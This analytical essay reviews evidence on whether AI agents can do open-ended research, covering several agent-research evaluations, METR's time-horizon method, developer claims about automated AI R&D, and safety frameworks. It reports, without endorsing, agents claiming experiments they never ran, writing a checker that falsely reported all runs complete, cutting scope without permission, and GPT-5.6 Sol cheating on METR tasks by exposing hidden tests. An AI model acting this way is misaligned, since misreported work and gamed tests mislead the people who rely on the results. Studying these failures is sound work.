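The coauthors disagree about whether the cause is a lack of creativity, poor reasoning, or agents getting stuck on an early conclusion. Any of these would lead an agent to keep adding caveats, so it is hard to tell them apart from the logs. A useful test would be to give a new agent the question and the negative reviews, but not the earlier agent's conclusion. If the new agent found a better approach, getting stuck would be the more likely explanation.

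The engineering went much better than the coauthors had expected. Before the runs, 9 of the 11 who answered predicted that an agent would get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents solved every technical problem except the harness bug. They ran hundreds of experiments, used hundreds of hours of processor time, and supplied code to reproduce every result in their papers.

Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. The personas agent also found that training only on the style of such answers did not have this effect. Africa considered this result significant, though mainly because it went against what researchers would expect from earlier work.

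### How much two rejections show

Two papers are a very small sample. Before seeing any results, 12 coauthors gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak accept. If that were right, both papers would fail 49% of the time. Even if an agent succeeded 75% of the time, both its papers would fail one time in 16. The number of rejections is therefore weak evidence, and most of what the study shows comes from how bad the papers were and how the agents behaved. Kirgis and colleagues also warn that agents might do better on incremental questions that need less creativity.

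The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, and had some stake in the evaluation as its coauthors. Africa's review shows the risk of bias. In a side note that he said he would leave out of a real review, he wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". Kirgis and colleagues reply that the papers were unambiguously poor and invite other experts to judge the available material.

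Some of the evidence doesn't depend on the reviewers' attitudes. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, and NeurIPS would have rejected them without review for exceeding its nine-page limit. The agents' own reviewers never accepted a draft, although the most lenient outside tool recommended accepting some early ones. Bias might have lowered the papers' scores by a point, but it is unlikely to have turned an acceptance into a rejection.

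The harness is a more serious concern. Because of the bug, OpenClaw crashed and restarted 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the personas run, and the agent lost some of its context each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered, because the two papers were about equally bad despite the different numbers of crashes. But the runs also had different questions, and losing context could easily make an agent forget its instructions.

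The evaluation team repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and saw nearly all of the same problems. The new agent's experiments were again too small, and its draft had badly formatted figures and no appendices. It made the opposite mistake with money, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It used most of the budget testing hypotheses before it began to scale up a promising one. It improved on the first run by finding a dataset with a real change in it, and it honestly reported a negative result. The published grades from the papers' authors cover only the two Opus 4.8 runs, so the assessment of this run is the evaluation team's own.

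A simple harness fault is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a harness built for research might still help. Eleven of the 12 coauthors said beforehand that a stronger harness would or might fix this kind of failure. After the pilot runs, the team had asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the harness, but it made sweeping changes based on a single example.

The core team's members are also known for arguing that AI is unlikely to start improving itself in a runaway process soon, and the results fit that view. They disclosed this, recorded predictions in advance and recruited coauthors who disagreed with them. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say they want critics on the core team next time. Outsiders can inspect the detailed logs of the personas run but not those of the TabPFN run, because the TabPFN paper isn't public yet. The account of the TabPFN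 run therefore depends on the team's own reading.

Finally, developers have since released stronger models. In the pilot runs, Opus 4.8 worked without extended reasoning and produced worse literature reviews and writing, so better models would probably improve at least those. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the evaluation on more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 may be a poor test of what AI can do here, because Anthropic limited its abilities in frontier AI research. *Into the Unknown* tested all three models and two newer ones on questions from other sciences.

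### Fifteen directions from scientists

For *Into the Unknown*, ten scientists, most with ties to US Department of Energy laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers. The topics include quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry and materials science. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published any of the follow-ups, and they thought each would be worth publishing if done well.

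One paper is about SNAP, a formula that predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them. SNAP relies on a hand-designed numerical description of each atom's surroundings, which the agent had to replace with one learned from data. The new version had to be at least as accurate as SNAP on the metal tantalum. For the highest rating, it also had to match SNAP's full accuracy with at most half the training data on the harder groups of examples, and show a similar saving on three other metals.

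About half of the directions have no single number to improve. In one, the agent had to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its result becomes wrong. In another, it had to test a hypothesis about how people perceive differences between colors. In both cases, the agent had to decide which experiments would answer the question.

Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, and a detailed specification listing every condition that the agent's own paper had to meet. Claude Opus 5 drafted the specifications and rubrics from the scientists' proposals, and the scientists then made 112 edits. There was no time limit, and the organizers relaunched an agent up to five times if it stopped before it considered its work complete. Runs averaged about 14 hours.

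A submission consisted of a paper, code and logs, and it had to meet three conditions:

1. *Integrity*: the work contains no fabricated or unverifiable claims. For example, every number in the paper must trace back to the logs.
2. *Completeness*: the agent delivered everything the specification required, such as a dated plan written before the evaluation runs.
3. *Sufficiency*: the results meet the scientist's conditions for success.

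Each condition has its own list of rubric items. A submission meets a condition under strict grading only if it passes every item, and under the looser rule if it passes at least 90% of them. The table shows how many of each agent's 15 submissions met each condition, with the strict count first and the 90% count second.

| Agent | Integrity | Completeness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 / 13 | 1 / 8 | 0 / 4 |
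| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 / 9 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 / 9 | 0 / 4 | 0 / 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 (each) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

None of the 135 submissions met all three conditions under strict grading, and 114 failed on integrity alone. Claude Opus 5.5 beat expert solutions on 86% of the score-improvement problems in REE but produced no valid papers.

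### What the strict rule hides

Strict grading makes a total of zero much more likely. Astra passed 84% of the items on completeness and sufficiency. At that rate, it would have about a 3% chance of passing all 20 items on a list if the items were independent. An item also counts as passed only if it gets the highest rating. In the SNAP task, the scientist distinguished a minimum result from a "substantial" one, so a paper could presumably reach the minimum and still fail.

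The 90% rule is more lenient, but it wouldn't have changed the overall result much. A valid paper must meet all three conditions, so an agent can't have more valid papers than papers that meet the hardest condition. Under the 90% rule, this limits Astra to four valid papers, Claude Opus 5.5 to three, GPT-5.6 Sol to one and the other agents to none. At most 8 of the 135 submissions (6%) would therefore be valid.

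Many of the failures concern records rather than scientific results. Required files or records were inadequate in 128 submissions, while 83 missed the scientist's targets. The other 52 were not marked down for missing a scientific target, but all of them failed something else. Records matter because they let other people check the result, but an agent that omits a dated plan has failed in a different way from one whose method doesn't work.

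To see why agents fell short, Lee and colleagues examined 64 of the runs. In 58, the agent was too lenient when it checked its own work. For example, Fable 5 planned to test four types of function at two settings, but its program launched them at only one. Fable 5 then wrote a checker that took its list of experiments from the same program, so the checker reported that all 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never started.

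In 34 runs, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and carried on. On the SNAP task, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that its method needed too much data and did worse than SNAP on all three other metals. After trying hard to improve the method, it wrote the paper around these failures instead of trying another approach. The TabPFN agent did much the same in the shadow evaluation. In 21 runs, the agent reduced the project's scope without permission, for instance by running fewer experiments.

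The scientists chose the research directions and the conditions for success, and the specifications also fixed parts of the method. For SNAP, the specification set how many random samples to draw at each amount of training data. These are guided tasks in the sense used here, although the exploratory ones leave much of the experimental design to the agent. Bad choices of question can't explain the poor results, which suggest that agents struggle to complete a project even when a specialist has defined success for them.

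There is no comparison with people, because nobody had carried out these follow-ups and so there was no human paper to grade. A good human paper might also fail an item or two. For a fair baseline, a few postdoctoral researchers would work from the same specifications and be graded by the same strict rule.

### GPT-6 Astra as contestant and judge

The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the nine agents. It graded each submission four times, and an item passed only if at least three of the four gradings passed it. If Astra favors its own work, its count of 11 integrity passes may be too high. It found no mismatch between paper and code in any of its own 15 submissions, but found a mismatch in each of the 15 from Claude Opus 4.8. Astra's papers may be much more accurate, or Astra may miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

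If the judge is biased towards itself, that casts more doubt on Astra's lead over the other agents than on the headline result. Such a bias would have made the judge more likely to find at least one valid paper by Astra, and it found none.

Lee and colleagues checked the judge against the scientists. Each original author received three anonymous papers, by Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and answered three questions about each. The researchers then split the answers into separate criticisms and looked for each one in the judge's grading:

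| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Judge agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the paper achieve the goal? | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Is it near the original paper in quality or impact? | 73 | 55 | 35 |

The judge therefore did very well on the question the rubrics were built for, but matched fewer than half of the criticisms about quality and impact. One scientist complained that a paper about SNAP summarized earlier work without explaining how that work motivated the new method. The judge rated this discussion highly because the paper compared the method with several others.

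This check didn't include any papers by Astra, so it can't show whether Astra favors its own work. It also can't show whether the judge was too harsh, because it counted how many of the scientists' criticisms the judge shared, and a judge that found fault with everything would score well.

The researchers also compared Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as judges by having each grade the same 52 submissions four times. Astra gave 87% of them the same overall grade all four times, compared with 58% for Opus 5.5. Consistency is a good reason to prefer Astra, but a biased judge can be consistent too. Comparing the two judges' grades for Astra's own papers would be more informative.

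### Honest papers in one study, unreliable ones in the other

The two studies seem to disagree about how honestly agents report their work. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the model's raw output and all of the code, and found no significant attempt to misrepresent results. The agents started with ambitious claims but dropped them when the evidence went against them. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft. The judge in *Into the Unknown*, by contrast, found 90 submissions where the paper didn't match the code, 85 with numbers that contradicted the records, and 68 that claimed work the agent had never done.

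Both studies included Claude Opus 4.8, so the choice of models doesn't fully explain the difference. All 15 of its papers in *Into the Unknown* failed on integrity. None passed even under the 90% rule, so the strict threshold doesn't explain the difference either.

This is partly because the teams counted different things. Kirgis and colleagues looked for agents that hid or distorted evidence to make a conclusion more attractive. The integrity rubric in *Into the Unknown* also covers careless mistakes, such as describing one method in the paper and using another in the code. The TabPFN paper might well have failed such a rubric, since Nguyen found that its main text and appendix described different tests. He praised the paper's honesty about its limitations, but a paper can be honest about those and still be wrong about what the agent did.

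Differences in definition don't as easily explain the claims of work that never happened, which the judge found in 9 of Opus 4.8's 15 submissions. But if 60% of its projects contain such a claim, there is a 16% chance that two projects would both be free of them, so the shadow evaluations might have found none by chance. Their harness also told the main agent to double-check the subagents' work, which probably removed some false claims. And a scientist's list of required experiments gives an agent more opportunities to claim work it hasn't done.

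The broader measure is more relevant to someone who wants to use an agent's paper, because a wrong number does the same damage whether the agent was careless or deceptive. But the logs are better evidence than a count of errors for judging whether the agent would deceive its users.

### Benchmarks that leave other decisions to the agent

Other benchmarks also end with a full report but leave different decisions to the agent. In *ResearchClawBench*, an agent receives a question, related literature and raw data from a published study, but not the study itself. One task is to use measurements of two black holes to limit the possible masses of a hypothetical particle. The agent chooses the analysis and writes the report, and the grader compares the report's evidence with the hidden paper's. A score of 50 means the report is as good as the paper, and a higher score means it goes further.

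The best of seven agents, Claude Code, averaged 21.5. Taking the best agent's result on each task raises the average to only 24.6. But one of the most common reasons for a low score was that the agent's experimental procedure didn't match the paper's. Those procedures may have been bad, or they may have been reasonable but different from the paper's. The models also predate Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

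*TRUTHINSIGHTBENCH* has 40 tasks in which the agent must decide what the data show. A well-supported negative result can earn as much credit as a positive one. Each agent's score depends mainly on the evidence for its two best claims, and proposing a test earns nothing unless the agent runs it. All four agents scored between 58 and 60 out of 100, but these totals overstate the quality of their evidence, which earned only about 44 of 80 points. About 15 points were bonuses, mostly for making several claims of moderate quality or for covering the original study's findings.

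The agents got almost no credit for testing whether a claim held on independent data, though some tasks supplied no second dataset. All four agents used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its extended reasoning switched off, so a stronger model might do much better. The benchmark also provides some evidence about the harness objection, because four quite different harnesses produced nearly the same average score. This suggests that general-purpose harnesses don't differ much in how well they support scientific judgment.

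A newer benchmark apparently leaves even the measure of success to the agent. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that the group Synthetic Sciences gave five models 25 machine-learning research challenges, with 12 hours and powerful graphics processors. The agents had to develop their own experiments and metrics, and all five models fell short of the target. How much freedom the agents have depends on how the target works. If the organizers score every agent on the organizers' own metric, an agent mainly has to guess what they value. But if they judge whether the agent chose a good metric, FrontierML tests a decision that is fixed in advance in REE and similar benchmarks.

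## What benchmark scores are used to claim about automated AI research

No benchmark directly measures how much AI speeds up AI research, so claims about this have to combine scores with assumptions. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls reproducing published results a prerequisite for original research, and cites the rapid saturation of CORE-Bench as a sign of progress. It also says that, according to METR, Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours, but METR's figure describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can work.

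Anthropic acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development. An agent could pass every test and still make little difference to a company whose researchers spend most of their time waiting for computing power.

### METR's time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates it:

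1. Professionals with about five years of relevant experience, on average, do each task as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. For some tasks, METR relies on estimates instead.
2. The agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the task's length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

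The curve has the form

*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

where *t* is the task's length, *h* is the time horizon and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 10 hours and *β* is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a task of 2.5 hours and a 20% chance on one of 40 hours.

These chances of success are averages over very different tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

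The tasks mostly come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and include the problems in RE-Bench. All of them are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so they are guided tasks. The professionals were new to each task. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who knows the project may be able to do much more in that time. Agents performed substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

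Many forecasts extend the trend in time horizons, but the trend depends on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) expanded its task set and changed its testing software, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Increasing the time horizon from 16 hours to 160, about a month of full-time work, requires 3.3 doublings, which would take 18 months at the old rate and 14 at the new one.

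A steady doubling time doesn't imply steady improvement either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. It found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes, but that difficulty rises with length beyond 30 minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

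### How cheating changes the estimate

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its task set has too little to offer at that length. GPT-5.6 Sol added another problem, because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

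| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task without cheating, while counting it as success credits the model with skills it may not have. Discarding attempts that involved cheating leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

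METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust, so the benchmark designed to measure long tasks contributed little to METR's conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development (R&D). METR based that conclusion on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

### Tasks that need judgment

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In its November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. In one new task, models designed evaluations that METR might use, and METR's staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

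The task behind the first result is closer to real research than a coding test is, because designing a useful evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring. How poorly the result reflects on the models depends on how often METR's staff would find a human colleague's proposal useful.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart greatly overstates what agents can do in practice. He points to internal data from OpenAI and Google that show much shorter time horizons on real work, and thinks the gap is growing. He attributes the gap to benchmark builders leaving out messy tasks because they need ones that a program can score.

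This is plausible and fits METR's own finding about automatic scoring. But the comparison has a selection problem, because as agents get better, researchers probably give them harder and vaguer tasks of the same nominal length. Success rates on real work could then rise slowly even if the agents were improving quickly.

### OpenAI's research intern

Developers also publish evidence from their own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

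By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labor. Agents were also succeeding more often at the tasks researchers gave them, according to an automated classifier. But someone intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

A success rate that includes tasks in which a researcher intervened measures the researcher and the agent together. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60 of 100 tasks, and a researcher intervened in 33 of those successes. The agent then succeeded alone on only 27% of the tasks. It might have completed some of the other 33 without help, so 27% is a lower bound on what it could do alone.

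OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. This is sensible for measuring success, but it probably removes many of the most open-ended tasks.

High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text the agents produced. That alone is weak evidence, since a research plan is much shorter than the code it leads to. But OpenAI says directly that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, so the "intern" is a claim about guided tasks. Fortune (2026) describes the company's next goal, for March 2028, as an automated researcher that could set its own research questions.

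### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI R&D, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is Anthropic's term for AL4 on a six-level scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL4 can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, whereas at AL3 it does large parts of a task under close human direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

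*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Anthropic built the index by collecting about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorting them into a hierarchy with 378 categories in its most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate instance of Claude assigned the levels.

Claude may share Anthropic's blind spots or overrate its own contribution. A second instance doesn't solve this because both may make the same mistakes. Staff could check the ratings by scoring a random sample themselves without seeing Claude's answers.

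The rise from under 1% to 26% is also hard to interpret because the scale has thresholds. If a quarter of the work was just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have moved all of it across that threshold. The index also measures who does the work, not how valuable the work is. A reader commented on Redwood Research's blog that having AI changes what work a company does. If agents write thousands of minor tests that nobody would otherwise have written, AI's share of the work goes up while research may hardly speed up.

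### The estimate that progress has doubled

To measure the speed-up more directly, METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

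Anthropic's previous estimates were below a doubling. The system card (the document that describes a model's tests and risks) for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7 times. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave at least 1.5 times. METR's estimate was higher than the Haiku figure because it included models that Anthropic hadn't released.

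METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration, and attributes roughly 80% of it to the use of AI. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster.

This is much better evidence about AI R&D than a score on CORE-Bench, but it has two serious weaknesses. First, the speed-up is a change in benchmark scores, and METR warns that an index of easily verified tasks may overstate the real improvement. Second, progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

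Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning either. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers move faster. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to embed outside evaluators with access similar to its employees'. This would let more people examine the evidence, though the public would still have to trust the evaluators.

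### Benchmark evidence in safety frameworks

Several developers have safety frameworks, which are policies that tie a model's safeguards to its capabilities. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Benchmarks are most useful in these frameworks for showing that a model is far below a threshold. METR used a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes this way when it judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed little risk from automated AI R&D. An agent that often fails at tasks lasting a few hours is unlikely to run a research program alone.

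This argument gets weaker as scores rise. A model that completes 16-hour tasks might or might not be able to automate research, so developers need other evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report used a survey of its staff to argue that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating R&D was very low. In a review, METR (2026) found this evidence inadequate, partly because the sample was small and Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, based on its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

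METR also criticized the report for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Six months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled while its researchers were still using AI mainly as an assistant. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks this crosses the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in Anthropic's safety policy.

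If a developer underestimates a model, it may train or release the model without safeguards that it needed. If it overestimates the model, it delays useful work, possibly including safety research, and people may take the next warning less seriously. Suppose safeguards cost *C* and would prevent a loss *L* that has probability *p*. They are worth the cost if

*pL* > *C*

If the loss would be 100 times the cost of the safeguards, a probability of loss above 1% is enough to justify them. Safeguards can therefore be justified even when a benchmark result suggests that danger is unlikely. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the upper end of the interval (40 hours under METR's standard method) matters more for safety than the estimate of 11.3 hours. But a large enough guess at the loss, *L*, can justify almost any restriction, so the rule needs a reliable estimate of *L*.

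OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra gives some idea of what a company loses by acting early. In August, OpenAI restricted where it ran Astra after finding preliminary evidence of dangerous cyber capabilities. The following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2%. Other models used about 85% of the freed computing power, so the restriction left little hardware idle, although researchers had presumably preferred to use Astra.

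*When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is not enough to measure or forecast automated AI R&D. It also warns that extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. If so, a safety framework that calls for action only after a clear benchmark result may trigger that action too late.

### Whether measurable tasks are enough

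Some people think that agents could greatly accelerate AI development just by improving scores. Much of the work has a natural metric, such as a model's training cost or speed. In REE, agents already beat established expert solutions on most such problems. People can keep choosing the metrics. Better models then make better agents, which improve the next models faster. This could lead to *recursive self-improvement* (RSI), in which AI systems develop their successors with little human help.

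The estimated doubling at Anthropic supports this view, because it happened without agents that run whole projects. Thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away and that there are no clear bottlenecks. METR likewise saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. But it said it wasn't confident, because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

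In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan expect agents to speed up narrow tasks, such as making existing systems more efficient, but not to bring about broad recursive self-improvement by improving scores alone. In the shadow evaluations, agents did poorly at deciding what evidence was good enough and when to start again. Developers also can't easily train these skills, because no program can quickly score them.

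New obstacles may also appear once the current ones are gone. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that few people recognized how important it was to build energy infrastructure for data centers until companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the data centers. If this pattern continues, METR's failure to find obstacles now is only weak evidence that none will appear later.

The doubling shows that AI can speed up improvement on measurable tasks, which both sides accept. They disagree about whether this will also speed up the rest of AI research.

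### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up when only part of the work gets faster. If a share *f* of the work becomes *k* times faster, the whole becomes

*S* = 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

times faster. Suppose a project takes 100 days and agents make 80% of the work 100 times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 0.8, but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 20.8 days and the speed-up is about 4.8. Even infinitely fast agents could only raise this to 5.

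The law also shows how large speed-ups on some tasks can produce only a modest overall gain. If 55% of the work became 12 times faster and the rest didn't change, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. Employees who claimed a twelvefold speed-up could therefore have been right about some of their tasks, even though the company's progress only doubled.

Anthropic saw this effect itself as Claude wrote more code and human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Yet in one of Anthropic's scenarios for the future, companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more while people still set the direction, The Decoder reports. If each person then gets 100 times as much done, the tasks people still do at today's speed could make up at most 1% of the current work.

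This calculation assumes that the mix of work stays fixed, but agents may reduce or increase the work left to researchers. In the 100-day project, researchers might spend 10 of the remaining 20 days choosing between designs. If they let agents test every design instead, and this doubles the automated work to 1.6 days, the project takes 11.6 days and the speed-up rises to 8.6. But if the agents' output requires 10 extra days of review, the project takes 30.8 days and the speed-up falls to 3.2. People who expect rapid acceleration assume that researchers will find many ways to replace their own work with agents' work, as in the first case.

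People still seem to make the main research decisions. Kanke notes that METR, in a 2026 assessment of agents inside four leading developers, found no sign that any of the companies had handed its research agenda or budget over to agents. This doesn't prove that agents would make these decisions badly, because a company might keep control for safety or accountability.

Setting an agenda may also take little time. If it takes 2% of the work time, Amdahl's law allows a speed-up of up to 50 times from automating the rest. But the law is only about time, and a bad question can waste all the work that follows. In the invented example from the start, a project had an 8.1% chance of success when the agent chose the question and the design, and 54% when people supplied both. An agent making those choices would have to run nearly seven times as many projects to get the same number of successes, and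 someone would still have to work out which had succeeded.
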